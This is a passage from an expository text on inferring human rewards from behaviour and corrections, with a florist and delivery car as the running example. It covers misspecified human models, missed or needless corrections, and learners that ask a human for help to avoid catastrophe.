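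The learner therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, such as the condition that the human does at least as well as the learner. This condition rules out a florist who always does the opposite of what she wants. It also rules out the harmful habit, but only by assuming she has none. Asking her about her habits would help only if the learner assumed her answers were true, because answers are behaviour too.

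In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a human's biases can be learned under weak assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the human's planner, assuming either that the human is close to optimal or that the rewards in some tasks are known. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the harm from using it in place of an exact planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

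### The wrong model of the human

Most methods simply assume a model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate asked how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before the learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Some departures are harmless. If the human chooses at random with a known temperature, and the learner assumes twice the true temperature, it infers a reward that is twice too large, which leads to the same decisions. (With a task reward, this error does matter. The learner would infer a total of 2(θ* + R), subtract R and arrive at 2θ* + R instead of θ*.)

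A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose the florist plans with γ = 0.5, but the car assumes 0.9. One morning R is 0.4 for both side streets, and she can take either the main road or the lane followed by the school street. The lane is then worth 0.3 to her and the school street −0.4. The second route has a value of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05, so she correctly takes it. With γ = 0.9, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.09, and the car infers that

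0.1·(θ₂ + 0.4) + 0.09·(θ₁ + 0.4) ≥ 0.

Her true numbers give −0.006, so the car rules out θ* even though she made no mistake. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

The learner's list of features can also be incomplete. Suppose the florist avoids the lane on market days because of the crowds, but the car's features describe only the roads. The car then infers that she dislikes cobbles more than she does. More corrections don't help, because no reward the car can represent explains them all. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm estimates how well any of its candidate rewards could explain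 what the person did. If someone pushes the arm much harder than necessary for the change in the known features, the push was probably about something else, and the robot changes its weights only a little. This makes the robot less likely to learn a wrong preference, but it still doesn't learn the missing one.

A human who is still learning makes errors that fade with time, and the bound of November 2026 handles these well. Suppose the florist is new in town and loses 1/√t on day t, which adds up to about 2,000 over a million days. With Δ = 2,000 and d = 10 preferences, √(Δ·√d) is about 80, so the car loses little more than she does, ignoring constant factors. The bound also keeps the car's total loss finite whenever the florist's is finite.

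*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies a person who doesn't know at first which options they like and finds out by trying them. The helping machine sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. People who do better on their own are not always easier to help, because a less successful way of choosing can reveal more about how much the person enjoyed the options they tried.

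### Missed mistakes and needless objections

In the 2017 protocol, the human also has to notice every mistake and object to nothing else. The papers don't calculate what happens if she misses a mistake or objects when there isn't one, but the answer follows from their proofs.

If the florist overlooks a mistake, the car receives no demonstration and, as long as it doesn't treat her silence as approval, leaves its knowledge set unchanged. The old limit still applies to the number of demonstrations, but the car can make more mistakes before reaching it. If she notices each mistake with a probability of at least q, independently of the others, the expected number of mistakes is at most the old limit divided by q. For the centroid learner with ten preferences and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit rises from 80 to 160 if she notices half of the mistakes. If she never notices one kind of mistake, q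 is zero and the limit disappears, so the car could cause the same unnoticed damage every day.

Suppose instead that she objects to a choice that was within her tolerance, and shows the car a slightly better one. The correction is valid, but it no longer implies a loss of more than ε, so the volume-based proofs that bound the number of mistakes fail. The learner that deletes old corrections doesn't need this minimum loss. As long as she still catches every real mistake, its bounds hold for both the number of mistakes and the total loss in rounds where she steps in, no matter how many minor corrections she makes. But no bound limits how often she corrects choices within her tolerance.

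The worst case is an objection that replaces a good choice with a worse one. On the wedding morning, the car might correctly propose the lane, but the florist might insist on the school street, which lowers her reward by 0.15. The two routes are 0.71 apart, so the round adds at most 0.15/0.71 = 0.21 to C. The limit on the car's regret then rises by at most 2 × 3 × 0.21, or about 1.3, according to the bound for deleted corrections. The car can recover from a few such mornings, but if she does this every week, the limit keeps growing and the car may learn to make the same mistake.

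### Asking before acting

All these learners find out what the human wants by making mistakes. If the car drives into a flooded underpass, it may never make another delivery and so never use what it learned. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the learner ask the human before it acts.

In each round, the learner sees the situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, it finds out what the human would do and does the same. Each action has a chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the learner never observes this chance. The product of these chances over all rounds is the chance that no catastrophe ever happens. Regret is the human's product minus the learner's, so the learner isn't held responsible for risks that the human would also have taken. Plaut and colleagues also assume that copying what the human does in a similar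 situation is at most slightly more dangerous than doing what the human would do in the current one.

Even so, a learner that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the distance to the nearer edge of the section, which averages 1 in 120,000. Over a million rounds spread evenly across the range, a learner that asks 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it is wrong about half the time. The probabilities of catastrophe add up to about 4, so the learner survives with a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 2%, while the human would certainly have survived. If the number of questions grows more slowly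 than the number of rounds, T, the number of sections can always be chosen to grow faster than the questions but more slowly than T. The chance of survival then falls towards zero.

The learner can do much better if the human's behaviour comes from a class that ordinary learners can learn with a limited number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question and the additional risk can then both shrink to zero as T grows. Their learner asks at random from time to time, and whenever it is about to do something it hasn't seen the human do in a similar situation.

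A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose the human follows one of 1,000 known policies with two possible actions. The learner uses the halving algorithm to suggest actions, and revises its list only after asking. It divides the range of situations into 10,000 cells, and asks in a random 2% of rounds. It also asks if it has never seen the human take the suggested action in the current cell. Over a million rounds, the expected number of questions is at most about 40,000:

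- The random questions number about 20,000.
- Of the other questions, at most 20,000 confirm the suggestion, one for each cell and action.
- At most 9 questions of either kind reveal that the suggestion was wrong, which is the halving algorithm's limit for 1,000 policies.

The learner has at least a 2% chance of detecting each wrong suggestion, so it makes at most 9/0.02 = 450 of them on average. It acts on one only if it has seen the human take the same action in the same cell. If danger changes no faster than in the previous example, each such action adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most 450/10,000, or 4.5%. The learner asks for help in about 4% of rounds.

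The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and ten intervals for each, there are ten billion cells. In a million rounds the learner might never see the same cell twice, in which case it would have to ask every time. If an adversary chooses the tasks, the condition on the human's behaviour also excludes a florist whose dislike of the school can be any number, because the mistakes can then continue forever. Plaut and colleagues prove a second version that can cover such preferences, but it requires the situations to be partly random.
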